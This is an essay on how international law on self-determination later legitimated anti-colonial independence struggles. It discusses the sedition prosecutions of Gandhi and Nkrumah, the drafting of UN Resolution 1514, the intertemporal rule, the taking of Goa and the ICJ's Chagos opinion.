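# Self-determination and the later legitimation of anti-colonial independence struggles

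## How colonial law made the demand for independence a crime

Self-determination is the right of a people to decide its own political status. Since the Second World War the term has chiefly meant the right of a colonised people to end colonial rule, because Asian and African movements used it that way while the European empires were breaking up. Britain alone had over fifty dependencies in 1945, not counting what are now India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Burma. According to the foreword of Rathbone's *Ghana* (1992), a volume of British official documents, the total had almost halved by the end of 1965, and only a handful remained by 1985.

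Many of the people who led the new states had first been to prison. Dutch judges in the East Indies sentenced Sukarno, later the first president of Indonesia, and a British magistrate in Kenya sentenced Jomo Kenyatta, who later led that country. Within a generation, the United Nations and most of its members were describing independence, the cause these men had worked for, as a people's right. Whether that change made their earlier acts lawful or only made them look different depends on what the law was when they acted.

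### Sedition in British India

Sedition is the crime of stirring up hatred or disobedience against the government. Section 124A of the Indian Penal Code covered it in British India. Thomas Macaulay, who chaired India's first law commission, finished a draft of the code in 1837 that included a clause against exciting "feelings of disaffection" towards the government. The code became law in 1860 without the clause. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Over the years, poets, students and even a village have been booked*, the omission was a mistake, which the government corrected ten years later by inserting section 124A.

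*The Great Trial*, a record of Gandhi's prosecution that his own paper printed in March 1922, includes the text of the sedition law then in force. The law applied to anyone who, by words, signs or "visible representation", brought or attempted to bring the King or the government of British India "into hatred or contempt", or excited or attempted to excite disaffection towards them. The heaviest penalty was transportation for life, or removal to a distant penal settlement, but a court could instead impose up to three years in prison, a fine, or both. An explanation in the law defined disaffection to include "disloyalty and all feelings of enmity". Two further explanations allowed writers to express disapproval of a government measure and try to change it by lawful means, provided that they excited no hatred, contempt or disaffection.

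The section did not require violence or a call to violence, and it made no exception for true statements. It did not need to mention independence to be used against people who demanded it. The two saving explanations protected criticism of the government's measures and actions, such as a complaint that a tax was too high. They gave much less protection to someone who argued that the British had no right to govern India at all. He might have got away with a dry constitutional petition, but the better he persuaded his readers, the more disaffection he excited and the stronger the case against him became.

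### Gandhi pleads guilty

Police arrested Mohandas Gandhi on 10 March 1922 over articles in his paper *Young India*. Eight days later, he and his printer, Shankarlal Banker, went on trial in Ahmedabad on charges based on three articles. The judge, C. N. Broomfield, explained that the High Court of Bombay had interpreted "disaffection" as political alienation or discontent, a spirit of disloyalty to existing authority, and both men pleaded guilty.

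The prosecutor, Sir Thomas Strangman, Advocate-General of Bombay, wanted a full trial despite the guilty pleas, so that the court could see the articles as part of an organised campaign to make government impossible. He granted that Gandhi insisted on non-violence, but asked what use that was when Gandhi also preached disaffection. He pointed to the recent disturbances in Bombay and at Chauri Chaura, which had ended in murder and the destruction of property. Judge Broomfield declined to hold a full trial but let Strangman make this argument when the court considered the sentence.

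Gandhi agreed with nearly all of it. He told the court that he could not dissociate himself from the crimes at Chauri Chaura, that he had known he was "playing with fire", and that if he went free he would do the same again. In his written statement, he explained that he had been a loyal subject and had raised an ambulance corps for the Empire in the Boer War. He turned against the Empire after the Rowlatt Act, which he called a law to rob the people of all real freedom, and the massacre at Jallianwala Bagh in the Punjab. On section 124A, he argued that no law can manufacture or regulate affection, so a person who feels none for a government should be free to express that fully, as long as he does not contemplate, promote or incite violence.

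Gandhi said that what he had done "in law is a deliberate crime" and appeared to him to be "the highest duty of a citizen", but he did not offer this as a defence. He told the judge either to resign, if he thought the law evil, or to impose the severest penalty, if he thought it good for the people of India.

Broomfield took neither course. He acknowledged that millions of Indians regarded Gandhi as a great patriot, but said his task was to judge him only "as a man subject to the law". He based the sentence on the case of Bal Gangadhar Tilak, an earlier nationalist leader convicted under the same section about twelve years earlier, and gave Gandhi two years' simple imprisonment on each count, six years in all. He added that if events allowed the government to release Gandhi early, "no one will be better pleased than I".

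Gandhi and the judge agreed that Gandhi was guilty under the wording of section 124A, and the court applied the section correctly. Gandhi denied that the law deserved obedience, which the judge declined to discuss. Gandhi's later vindication therefore cannot have come from the correction of a judicial error.

### Why international law offered no defence

A colonial court had to apply colonial law. Whether a nationalist could appeal beyond the court to international law, the law between states, needs some explanation because no parliament makes that law.

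Much of international law consists of treaties, which are written agreements that bind only the states that join them. Customary international law is unwritten, and it binds states because they generally follow a practice and accept it as legally required. Lawyers call that acceptance *opinio juris*, and a practice without it is only a habit. For example, governments regularly send condolences when a foreign head of state dies, but none of them believes the law requires this.

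In 1945 the United Nations added a third kind of text, the General Assembly resolution. Each member state has one vote in the Assembly. Most resolutions are recommendations and are not binding by themselves, but they can affect customary international law, because a vote may be evidence of what states believe the law to be. Recognition is a state's formal acceptance that another entity is a state or a government. Each government decides for itself whether to grant it, often for policy reasons.

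Before 1945, none of this helped colonial subjects much. An ordinary colony counted as the territory of the state that ruled it, so unrest there was that state's domestic affair, like a riot in its own capital, and other governments had no legal standing to object. Protectorates and League of Nations mandates had a separate status, at least on paper.

The best statement of the position comes from a non-colonial dispute over the Åland Islands, which lie in the Baltic between Sweden and Finland. In 1920 Sweden asked for a plebiscite to let the islanders choose between the two countries, and Finland replied that this was an internal matter. The Covenant, the League of Nations' founding treaty, barred the League's Council from making recommendations on questions that international law left solely to one state. The Council therefore asked three jurists whether this was such a question. They met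 in Paris and answered in September.

The League of Nations' *Report of the International Committee of Jurists* (1920) acknowledged that self-determination was important in politics, "especially since the Great War", but denied that it was law. The Covenant did not mention it, and the jurists held that its recognition in some treaties could not put it on the same footing as "a positive rule of the Law of Nations", meaning a rule actually in force. In their view, unless a treaty provided otherwise, the right to dispose of national territory belonged to the sovereign state. A national group could not separate simply by expressing the wish to, and no other state could claim the separation on its behalf. The jurists also argued that any other answer would risk instability and endanger the international community.

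The jurists left two openings. They gave no opinion on what would follow if a state committed "a manifest and continued abuse of sovereign power" against part of its population, since neither side had alleged it. They also limited the rule to states that were already fully formed. Where revolution or war had left sovereignty unsettled, the ordinary rules did not apply and self-determination could. Finland had broken from Russia only in 1917 and then fallen into civil war, so the jurists found that the League could hear the dispute after all.

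The jurists also did not treat recognition alone as proof that Finland was sovereign. Soviet Russia, Sweden and France had all recognised the country by early January 1918, but the jurists did not date its sovereignty from then. They required a stable government that could assert itself without foreign troops, and found none before about May of that year.

The jurists' opinion dealt with national groups inside a state, not with empire, and nobody had asked them about India or the Gold Coast. Their main premise still applies to colonies if a colony is part of the ruler's national territory. The colonial powers took this for granted in 1920, and an Indian nationalist who cited self-determination in court would have been citing a political principle rather than a legal right.

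### Nkrumah goes from prison to government

In 1950 a colonial conviction could be legally sound and still carry little weight. Kwame Nkrumah led the Convention People's Party in the Gold Coast, the British colony that is now Ghana. In January 1950 he launched Positive Action, a campaign of strikes and non-cooperation for self-government. Hansard (1950), the official record of the British Parliament, lists the resulting charge as inciting others to an illegal strike, contrary to section 6 of a Gold Coast ordinance of 1941. Fenner Brockway, a Labour MP, protested that offences of this kind arose from trade union demands or demands for political freedom. He asked for the sentences to be reduced, but the minister promised only to look into it.

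In his autobiography, *Ghana*, Nkrumah (1957) recalled that the magistrate distinguished between organising a strike to further a trade dispute and trying to coerce the government, and held that Nkrumah had done the latter. By his own account, Nkrumah had hardly any defence. He denied a part in some of the strikes but admitted that the prosecution's facts were fairly accurate. He received two sentences of a year each. A court in Cape Coast then added a third year for sedition, because a newspaper he published had carried an article called "A Campaign of Lies". Labour law thus accounted for two of the three years, and a colonial government that wanted to stop a campaign for independence could use more than one statute.

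Kwame Nkrumah was still in prison when the Gold Coast voted under a new constitution in February 1951. The returning officer had accepted his nomination for Accra. The Colonial Secretary, James Griffiths, told the Commons that only the Supreme Court could rule on Nkrumah's eligibility, and only after the election (Hansard 1951). Rathbone's documents show that in the towns, the five candidates of Nkrumah's Convention People's Party won 58,858 votes, while their eight opponents won a total of 5,574. The party also won 29 of the 33 rural seats.

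On 12 February the governor, Sir Charles Arden-Clarke, announced that he was remitting the rest of the sentences on Nkrumah and six others. The official reason, which Griffiths repeated in Parliament two days later according to Hansard, was to mark the inauguration of the new constitution. But the Spectator's *The Choice for Mr. Nkrumah* (1951) held that the governor "had clearly no alternative", since Nkrumah could make the constitution work and could hardly be expected to do so from prison. By the end of the month his party held six ministries. Time's *Sunrise on the Gold Coast* reported that the governor made him Leader of Government Business, with most of the powers of a prime minister. It also reported that Nkrumah wore a cap embroidered with the letters P.G., for Prison Graduate, and that the director of prisons resigned rather than take orders from a former inmate.

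In 1942 Sir Alan Burns, then governor of the Gold Coast, warned London in a despatch printed by Rathbone that colonial peoples were learning that governments ignored popular feeling until it broke out in disturbances. He thought this was a main reason why they chose agitators over moderate men as leaders.

Nkrumah's release did not overturn his conviction. Griffiths had spoken of remitting the remaining part of the sentences, which cancels only the time still to serve, although *The Spectator* called the release a pardon. No court quashed the conviction, and the United Nations played no part in the release. Britain, which had jailed Nkrumah, accepted him as head of a government because he had won an election and it needed him. Independence followed in March 1957.

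### Three senses of retroactive legitimation

Retroactive legitimation is the later acceptance of an act that was unlawful at the time. This can mean three different things, so saying that history vindicated Nkrumah is imprecise. His case can illustrate all three, but only the last happened in 1951.

1. A lawmaker changes the law backwards. Suppose that a new Gold Coast statute had provided that inciting the strike of 1950 was never an offence.
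2. An authority declares that a right existed already. Suppose that an international court had later found that the people of the Gold Coast were entitled to independence in 1950, whatever the colony's ordinances provided.
3. People re-evaluate the act while the law stays as it was. The governor released Nkrumah and worked with him, and the conviction stood.

Only an authority with power over a law can change it retroactively, normally the colonial state or the new state that inherits its statute book. Declaring a right raises a different difficulty. Self-determination is a people's claim against a state, so a further argument is needed to show that it invalidates an individual's conviction. The Gold Coast could have been entitled to independence in 1950, and the man who incited a strike for it could still have broken a valid ordinance.

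Re-evaluation needs no legal authority, so it is the easiest to obtain and the easiest to mistake for one of the others. Gandhi's case shows how far it can go alone. Independent India honoured him as a founder but kept sedition a crime. In 2012, section 124A protected the government established by law in India, with no mention of a king. The Library of Congress's *Sedition Law in India* (2012) describes how Mumbai police arrested a cartoonist, Aseem Trivedi, on a sedition charge for allegedly mocking the constitution and the national emblem. Britain had abolished its own sedition law two years earlier. Section 124A was still in force in 2019, 72 years after British rule ended (Index on Censorship, 2019).

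## How Resolution 1514 turned a principle into a right

The United Nations Charter had been in force for more than four years when a magistrate sentenced Nkrumah in 1950, but it gave him nothing he could have used in court. The United Nations' *Article 1 (2)*, part of the organisation's commentary on its own practice, quotes the Charter, which makes it a purpose of the UN to build good relations between countries based on respect for "the principle of equal rights and self-determination of peoples". Article 55, on economic and social cooperation, uses the same phrase. States can respect a principle in many ways, and these words don't entitle a particular people to demand anything from the state that rules it. The French text of Article 1(2) is stronger because it refers to the peoples' *droit*, or right, to decide for themselves.

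Article 73 of the UN Charter set out duties towards non-self-governing territories, whose peoples did not yet govern themselves. In practice, these were colonies. The state that governed such a territory, called the administering power, had to develop self-government there and send the UN information about the territory's conditions. Article 73 set no deadline for self-government, which could stop short of independence. Trust territories, most of them former League of Nations mandates, came under separate chapters of the Charter with closer UN supervision.

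The UN General Assembly began to use the word "right" well before 1960. *Separation of the Chagos*, a 2019 advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice, lists Resolution 637 of December 1952 and two later resolutions, from 1953 and 1957, that affirmed a right to self-determination. Governments were also trying to write the right into two human rights treaties, but they had still not agreed on a definition by 14 December 1960, as Britain's delegate complained that afternoon in the General Assembly's *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960).

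Outside the UN, Asian and African governments met at Bandung in Indonesia in 1955 and agreed on principles for dealing with colonialism. African states restated them at Accra, Monrovia and Addis Ababa between 1958 and 1960. The United Nations yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* records that the sponsors of Resolution 1514 called their text the culmination of those principles. By then the sponsors also had enough votes to pass it. Seventeen African countries became independent in 1960, and Cameroun's delegate counted seventeen new African and Asian members at that year's session.

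### The Soviet draft and its rival

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed a declaration to the Assembly on 23 September 1960, arguing that more than 100 million people still lived under colonial oppression. His draft demanded immediate independence for all colonies, an end to possessions and leased areas on other countries' territory, and respect for the equality and territorial integrity of all states. Britain replied that some 500 million people had gained independence from British rule since 1939, while the Soviet Union had forcibly absorbed all or part of six countries with 22 million people.

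Many Asian and African delegations shared the Soviet aim but did not want their cause to become another quarrel between East and West. On 28 November Cambodia introduced a separate text on behalf of 26 of them, and 43 states eventually sponsored it. Indonesia's delegate said the drafting took about four weeks and produced a compromise between views that were very far apart.

On 14 December, the Assembly rejected the three Soviet demands by only 35 votes to 32, with 30 abstentions. It rejected the rest of the Soviet draft by 43 to 25, with 29 abstentions. The Soviet delegation then tried to add a deadline to the Asian-African text, which would have required the colonial powers to negotiate with representatives of the colonies and all the colonies to be independent by the end of 1961. That amendment failed by 47 to 29, with 22 abstentions.

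India sponsored the Asian-African text but abstained on the deadline. Its delegate explained that the sponsors wanted a declaration of principles that people could cite at any time, which a target date did not suit. He also argued that negotiations might bring in conditions, while the sponsors were demanding immediate steps without any. The date also mattered legally, because a demand for independence by 1961 would have gone out of date within thirteen months, while a general statement of a right could not.

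The Assembly then adopted the Asian-African draft as Resolution 1514 by 89 votes to none, with nine abstentions.

### Who abstained, and why

The nine were Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, Spain, the Union of South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

David Ormsby-Gore, speaking for Britain, told the Assembly that his government shared the sponsors' basic objectives and that the problem was the wording. He argued that the condemnation of alien domination could not apply to British territories, because Britain governed them in accordance with the Charter. He thought a declaration on colonies was the wrong place to define self-determination. He also believed that each people should work out the method and timing of independence with the administering power.

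Portugal's delegate complained that the Assembly had not discussed the text carefully enough and that the text left out the new colonialism of recent decades, by which he plainly meant Soviet rule over other nations. He accepted that Charter principles should apply in trust territories and others "in regard to which there may be international obligations", wording that allowed Portugal to deny it had any such obligations in Africa.

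Australia had argued earlier in the debate that colonialism was a necessary transitional phase, and that great physical difficulties had slowed progress in eastern New Guinea. New Zealand agreed about the transitional phase but voted for the resolution. The Netherlands, which still governed the western half of New Guinea, also voted for it. Belgium, France, Spain and South Africa spoke during the debate to answer charges against their governments.

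The United States objected that the resolution treated complete independence as the only acceptable goal, although the Charter also allowed self-government within a larger state. But the Americans had planned to vote in favour until five days before the vote. On 9 December President Eisenhower received a letter from the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, asking him at least to abstain and so dissociate both countries from a resolution with "no connection with reality" (*Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*). Macmillan added that Christian Herter, the American secretary of state, had called the resolution nauseating.

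The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, from the State Department's published papers, reconstructs the rest of the day from records of telephone calls. Herter pointed out that the resolution would pass however the United States voted. Eisenhower answered that "a question arises when our strongest ally feels this way", and by evening he had ordered an abstention. In *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Eisenhower (1960) promised that his delegation would blame the abstention on the wording of certain paragraphs and support the general principles.

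On 19 December, Edward Heath explained the government's vote to the Commons by saying that the resolution "was against the whole tenor of British colonial policy under many Administrations" (Hansard, 1960). This is hard to reconcile with Ormsby-Gore's claim of common objectives, and either statement could be cited as evidence of what Britain believed the law to be in 1960.

### The seven paragraphs

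The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960) opens by restating the UN Charter's faith in human rights and the equal rights of nations. The sponsors thereby presented their text as a continuation of the Charter. The operative part, in which the Assembly declares its position, has seven numbered paragraphs.

Paragraph 1 declares that subjecting peoples to "alien subjugation, domination and exploitation" denies fundamental human rights, violates the Charter and obstructs world peace. Ormsby-Gore's reply shows that a government could accept all of this and still deny that its own administration amounted to subjugation.

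Paragraph 2 of the resolution turned self-determination from a principle into a right. In it, the Assembly declared that "all peoples have the right" to self-determination and that by virtue of this right they freely determine their political status. The Charter had listed self-determination as a principle to guide relations between nations, whereas paragraph 2 treats it as a right that peoples hold and can claim against a state. The present tense of "have" is also consistent with the Assembly describing a right that peoples already had.

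Under paragraph 3, a lack of political, economic, social or educational preparation "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". This countered the standard argument for prolonging colonial rule. Britain accepted the paragraph on the understanding that "pretext" meant a fabricated excuse. The United States worried that the paragraph made preparation irrelevant.

Paragraph 4 calls for an end to armed action and repression against dependent peoples. It mattered most to people whom colonial governments were prosecuting.

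Paragraph 5 requires "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the peoples of trust territories, non-self-governing territories and any others not yet independent, without conditions and in accordance with their freely expressed will. Delegates who praised this paragraph disagreed about its meaning. India thought "immediate steps" might mean immediate independence. Britain took the phrase to mean that preparations for the final transfer should begin at once, without deliberate delay. Canada, which voted in favour, denied that the paragraph would force independence on a territory regardless of its wishes or readiness.

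In paragraph 6 the Assembly condemned any attempt to disrupt "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country". The obvious use of this is to stop a departing ruler from carving up a colony, but several governments also wanted to use it to support their own territorial claims. Indonesia, which had helped to draft the paragraph, said it covered its claim to Dutch-held western New Guinea. The Dutch delegate protested that this would give self-determination to every people in the world except the one living there. Guatemala withdrew its own amendment on the understanding that paragraph 6 already protected its claim to British-ruled Belize, and Morocco cited its claim to Mauritania. A neighbour could therefore invoke the paragraph to justify taking over a colony whose people might have preferred their own state.

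Paragraph 7 calls on all states to observe the Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the new declaration on the basis of equality and non-interference.

### What it offered people on trial or in prison

Paragraph 4 states that all "armed action or repressive measures of all kinds directed against dependent peoples shall cease" so that those peoples can exercise their right to independence "peacefully and freely".

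The phrase "repressive measures of all kinds" fits a sedition charge for a speech in favour of independence quite well, but it is unclear what else it covers. The American delegate objected that the unqualified wording seemed to rule out even legitimate measures to keep law and order. A literal reading might stop the colonial police from arresting a rioter. A narrower and more workable reading would protect peaceful campaigning and leave the ordinary criminal law in force. If the text had existed in 1922, Gandhi could have used that reading to defend his articles in *Young India*, but the men who committed the murders at Chauri Chaura could not have used it.

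Resolution 1514 gave less support to people who took up arms for independence. Ceylon's delegate told the Assembly that the right of conquest gives conquered peoples a right of rebellion, to be used "peacefully if we may, forcibly if we must". The resolution does not include a right of rebellion, and the Assembly dealt with armed struggle only in later texts.

Paragraphs 1 and 2 might also help a defendant, since they support the claim that his cause was just and his people had a right to independence. But the resolution did not repeal any of the statutes that colonial courts applied, and it does not mention convictions, sentences, pardons or amnesties. Paragraph 4 only requires repression to cease from then on. A man already in prison for sedition when the resolution was adopted on 14 December 1960 still needed a governor, an appeal court or a new government to grant him early release.

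The resolution therefore did not change the law retroactively, which is the first sense of retroactive legitimation. It could fit the second sense, declaring an existing right, but only if that right was already law or became law through what states did and believed.

### What counts as a colony

Resolution 1514 gave rights to peoples in non-self-governing territories, but neither it nor the Charter set out how to identify such a territory. In 1949 the General Assembly had set up a committee to study the question. The Assembly adopted a test in Resolution 1541 on 15 December 1960, the day after it adopted Resolution 1514.

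Under this test, a non-self-governing territory is geographically separate from the country administering it and "distinct ethnically and/or culturally". Algeria, for example, would meet both conditions in relation to France, since it lies across the Mediterranean and most of its people were Arabs or Berbers. A people ruled from across a land border would usually fail the first condition. The test's immediate purpose was to decide which states had to report to the UN under Article 73, and the resolution treated that reporting as an international obligation. Some delegates concluded more broadly that a state could no longer treat its colonies as solely a matter of its own policy.

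Resolution 1541 also allowed the reporting to stop once a territory reached full self-government by becoming an independent state, freely associating with one, or integrating with one. Alaska and Hawaii had become American states in 1959, and the Assembly adopted a resolution that year on ending the reports about them. The United States said that the people of Puerto Rico had freely chosen association as a self-governing commonwealth, while Cuba wanted the Assembly to recommend self-determination and sovereignty for the island.

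These alternatives answered part of the American complaint that Resolution 1514 recognised only independence. They also suited very small territories, and Britain alone administered 29 with fewer than a million people each, including 14 with fewer than 100,000. But a ruler could annex a colony and call it integration. One delegate objected that the resolution treated UN supervision of integration as merely desirable in certain circumstances, although states had often integrated colonies against their inhabitants' will. The International Court of Justice has since held that any of the three outcomes must express the free and genuine will of the people concerned.

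### The Committee of Twenty-Four

The Soviet delegation had also proposed an amendment for the Assembly to return to implementation at its next session. It won 41 votes to 35 but fell short of the necessary two-thirds. India and Cameroun predicted that the question would come back anyway. On 27 November 1961 the Assembly adopted Resolution 1654, which created a special committee to monitor how states carried out the declaration. Diplomats call it the Committee of Twenty-Four, after the number of its members.

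The committee examined territories one at a time and reported to the Assembly. In the mid-1960s, for instance, it found that the constitution of Mauritius gave the people's representatives no real legislative or executive powers, and that Britain and its officials held nearly all authority. The United Nations' *Declaration on Independence for Colonial Countries and Peoples* lists the committee's 1967 agenda, which ranged from Southern Rhodesia and the Portuguese territories to Pitcairn and St. Helena. The committee could make suggestions and recommendations but could not order a state to leave. In practice, its work meant that an administering power now had to account publicly for each of its colonies.

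### From recommendation to law

An administering power that disliked Resolution 1514 could object that the General Assembly is not a legislature and that voting for a recommendation is not the same as signing a treaty. A state that abstained had agreed to even less. On this view, 89 governments expressed a strong wish on 14 December 1960 but did not change the law.

The objection is correct about the resolution taken alone, and the International Court of Justice also describes Resolution 1514 as formally a recommendation. But a recommendation can be evidence of *opinio juris*, the belief that a practice is a matter of law, which customary law requires in addition to the practice itself. To decide whether a resolution is such evidence, the court considers its content, the conditions in which the Assembly adopted it, and whether states accepted it as a statement of law. The court found in 2019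 that Resolution 1514 met this test, but in December 1960 the evidence was mixed.

The resolution's content is the easiest part to assess. It is mostly worded as rules, with phrases such as "All peoples have the right" and "shall cease", although paragraph 3 uses only "should". The conditions of its adoption are more mixed. No state voted against it, and none of the abstainers denied outright that the right existed. But Britain, which administered most of the people living in dependent territories, abstained, and votes by states without colonies are weaker evidence of a duty to give colonies up.

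The statements of belief are also mixed. Cyprus ranked the resolution second only to the Charter and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. India called it a declaration of principles and a source of "inspiration and guidance", which could describe a statement of either law or hope. The Netherlands voted for it despite doubts about some of its wording, and the United States abstained but professed support for its principles.

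The remaining element of custom was state practice. The peoples of 28 more non-self-governing territories became independent during the 1960s, and the court saw a clear relationship between the resolution and what followed. The number alone does not show why the administering powers left. Britain had given up the Gold Coast for political reasons before the resolution was adopted. Later withdrawals would count towards custom only if there were signs that governments thought they owed independence to the people concerned, and had not merely decided that the colony was no longer worth keeping.

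## From what date the right existed

If self-determination became law at some point after 1945, the date matters because international lawyers normally judge an act by the law in force when it took place. Under this principle, called the intertemporal rule, a right that someone still claims must also satisfy later law. The standard statement of the rule comes from the Island of Palmas arbitration between the United States and the Netherlands.

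### The Island of Palmas

Palmas, also called Miangas, lies about halfway between Mindanao in the Philippines and the Nanusa islands, which were part of the Dutch East Indies. The United States believed it had acquired the island from Spain in 1898, along with the rest of the Philippines. A visit by the American general Leonard Wood in January 1906 revealed that the Netherlands considered Palmas Dutch. After nearly twenty years of correspondence, the two governments agreed to let a single arbitrator decide and chose Max Huber of Zurich.

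In the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Island of Palmas Case (or Miangas)* (1928), the United States based its claim first on discovery. A Spanish explorer had apparently seen the island in October 1526, and the Americans argued that nothing had happened since to end Spain's title. Both governments accepted that sixteenth-century law determined the discovery's effect. Huber assumed for the sake of argument the version of that law most favorable to the American claim, under which merely sighting land made a state its sovereign.

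Huber then asked whether Spain still had that title in 1898, when it ceded the Philippines to the United States. He distinguished the creation of a right from its continued existence, which "shall follow the conditions required by the evolution of law". By the nineteenth century, the law required a state to occupy territory effectively to claim sovereignty over it. Spain had shown no sign of administering Palmas, so a sighting in 1526 could no longer support its claim, and it could not cede rights it did not have. The Netherlands had exercised authority there peacefully over a long period, and Huber awarded it the island.

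Suppose that a European state conquered an African kingdom in 1900 and still ruled it in 1961. If the law of 1900 allowed states to acquire territory by conquest, the conquest was lawful under the rule on creation, and a later ban does not make it unlawful. But the state still claims the territory in 1961, so its title must also meet the law of 1961. If that law gives the inhabitants a right to decide their own political status, the conquest is no longer enough, and the state must obtain their free consent or hand over power.

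This goes further than Huber did. He asked only whether a state had actually governed the territory, and a colonial power with a police post in every district would have easily passed that test. Anyone who uses his award against colonial rule must show separately that self-determination had become a legal condition of title, and when. The argument also doesn't apply to the period before that date. A title that failed in 1961 could have been valid in 1950, and so could the convictions that colonial judges handed down under it.

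### Goa

Portugal conquered Goa in the sixteenth century and still held it, along with the smaller territories of Daman and Diu, when India became independent. On 17 December 1961 India sent about 45,000 troops against a garrison of about 3,500. The fighting lasted two days and killed 22 Indians and 30 Portuguese.

On Huber's reasoning, Portugal had a strong argument that it had acquired Goa lawfully but a weak one for keeping it. The General Assembly had adopted Resolution 1514, with Portugal abstaining, a year before India took Goa in 1961, and Portugal could not show that the Goans had freely chosen its rule.

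The Security Council met on 18 December at Portugal's request. According to the journalist Sanjeev Sharma, the request for a debate got seven votes, the minimum needed. The Soviet delegate opposed it, arguing that the matter was exclusively within India's domestic jurisdiction. Finland had used the same argument over the Åland Islands in 1920, and colonial powers had long relied on it to keep other governments out of their colonies.

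India told the Council that this was a colonial question. It argued that Portugal had occupied part of India illegally, by conquest, and had no sovereign right there. Goa, it said, was an integral part of India, so no legal frontier separated the two and India could not commit aggression by entering Goa. In India's view, the Council could properly only tell Portugal to leave and give effect to the Assembly's resolutions on the freedom of dependent peoples, of which Resolution 1514 was the most important.

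Calling Portugal's original conquest of Goa illegal means applying twentieth-century standards to the sixteenth century, which the intertemporal rule forbids. The argument from the General Assembly's resolutions is better, because it challenges the title Portugal was still claiming in 1961. However, Resolution 1514 gave the right to self-determination to peoples, while India was asserting a claim to territory, and if Goa had always been Indian, the Goans had nothing left to decide.

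Showing that Portugal ought to leave also did not show that India was entitled to expel it, and the critics concentrated on this gap. According to Sharma, the American Secretary of State told India's ambassador that the United States "deeply regrets the use of force". The French delegate expressed his government's astonishment and sorrow, according to the record of the UN Security Council. The United States, France, Turkey and Britain proposed a resolution that called for an immediate end to hostilities. In a written answer in the records of the UK Parliament (1962), Edward Heath explained that the Soviet veto had blocked the resolution and that he knew of no further steps Portugal was contemplating.

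Because of the veto, the Council neither condemned nor approved the invasion. Portugal refused to recognise Indian sovereignty until 1974, after a revolution in Lisbon. In July 1963 the Council voted eight to none, with three abstentions, to reject Portugal's claim that its overseas territories were simply part of Portugal. It also called on Portugal to accept its colonies' right to self-determination and to grant an unconditional political amnesty. This is good evidence against Portugal's title by 1963, but it doesn't help justify India's use of force.

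### What the Court decided about Chagos

The fullest judicial answer on timing concerned the Chagos islands, which Britain had governed as a dependency of Mauritius since 1814. In September 1965 the colony's leaders agreed in principle to give up the islands, on condition that Britain would return them later. Britain put them in a new colony, the British Indian Ocean Territory, and made the largest island, Diego Garcia, available for an American base. It removed all the inhabitants between 1967 and 1973. Mauritius became independent without the islands in 1968.

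In 2017 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The answer depended on whether the people of Mauritius had a legal right to self-determination when Britain detached the Chagos Islands in 1965. Some participating governments argued that the right was firmly part of customary law by then, and others argued that it was not.

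The International Court of Justice's *Legal Consequences of the Separation of the Chagos Archipelago from Mauritius* (2019) uses the period set by the General Assembly's question, from the archipelago's separation in 1965 to Mauritius's independence in 1968. The judges said they would also consider how the law had developed since the UN Charter, because practice and its acceptance as law "are consolidated and confirmed gradually over time". They would use texts from after 1968 if these confirmed or interpreted rules that already existed.

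This reasoning could be circular. A 1970 text can confirm that a rule existed in 1965 only if earlier evidence also shows that it did. Without that evidence, the judges would be backdating the rule.

The Court read the Charter's provisions on colonies as a system meant to lead colonial peoples towards exercising their right to self-determination. It then called Resolution 1514 a "defining moment", relying on its wording, the fact that no state voted against it, and the wave of independence that followed. It added that no state taking part in the vote had contested the right, and that some states had said they abstained because of the time needed to put it into practice.

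Britain had granted Mauritius independence but kept part of its territory, so the Court also had to consider whether a colony could be divided. It held that the right belongs to the people of the whole territory, so a ruler cannot detach part of it unless the people freely agree. Nobody had shown the Court a case after 1960 in which a UN body had accepted such a detachment as lawful. The Court also held that the 1965 agreement was not an international agreement, because Mauritius was a colony under Britain's authority, and it found no free and genuine expression of the people's will.

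The number of new states proves little without an inquiry into why each ruler left, and the Court made no such inquiry. Its account of the abstentions also favours its conclusion by leaving out that Britain, besides wanting more time, had objected to the definition of self-determination.

A General Assembly resolution of 16 December 1965 is more persuasive. In it, the Assembly warned that taking the islands for a military base would contravene Resolution 1514, and invited Britain not to dismember Mauritius. This too was a recommendation, but the Assembly adopted it only weeks after Britain detached the islands, and it dealt directly with that detachment.

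### Declaring a right or creating one

The Court concluded that Resolution 1514 had a "declaratory character" with regard to self-determination as a customary rule. Lawyers call a text declaratory if it states a right that already exists, and constitutive if it creates one.

Read strictly, the Court's phrase means that the right was already custom on 14 December 1960. But the Court had set out to establish when the right "crystallized", which suggests a process with an end, and it never said when that process ended. The vote may have confirmed an existing rule, or it may have completed the agreement needed to create one. The Court did not have to choose, because Britain detached Chagos in 1965, and the right existed by then on either reading. The Court therefore left open whether the right already applied to events of the 1950s.

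The case for a later date starts from the nine abstentions on the resolution. Customary law on decolonisation has to bind the states that have colonies, and most of those states abstained. On this view, the decisive text is the Declaration on Friendly Relations, which the Assembly adopted by consensus in 1970 and which includes self-determination among the "basic principles of international law". If the right only became binding then, Britain did not violate it by detaching the islands five years earlier.

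The Court treated the 1970 declaration as confirmation of an existing rule, but the text doesn't settle whether the rule already existed. Governments may agree by consensus because they have long accepted a rule or because they have only just accepted it. Earlier events support the Court's view. In December 1966 the Assembly adopted two human rights treaties that both open with the right of all peoples to self-determination and require states with colonies to promote it. Britain itself had been reporting to the UN on Mauritius as a non-self-governing territory. A date in the mid-1960s therefore looks defensible, while December 1960 is harder to defend because so much of the supporting practice came later.

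*Separate Opinion of Judge Sebutinde* cites earlier evidence. In December 1950 the Assembly asked the Commission on Human Rights to study how to ensure the right of peoples and nations to self-determination. In February 1952 it noted that the right was already recognised as a fundamental human right, and it wanted the planned human rights treaties to include it. In December 1952 it urged member states to promote the right in non-self-governing and trust territories. Sebutinde argues that a series of resolutions can show a legal belief taking shape, even if no single resolution would be enough.

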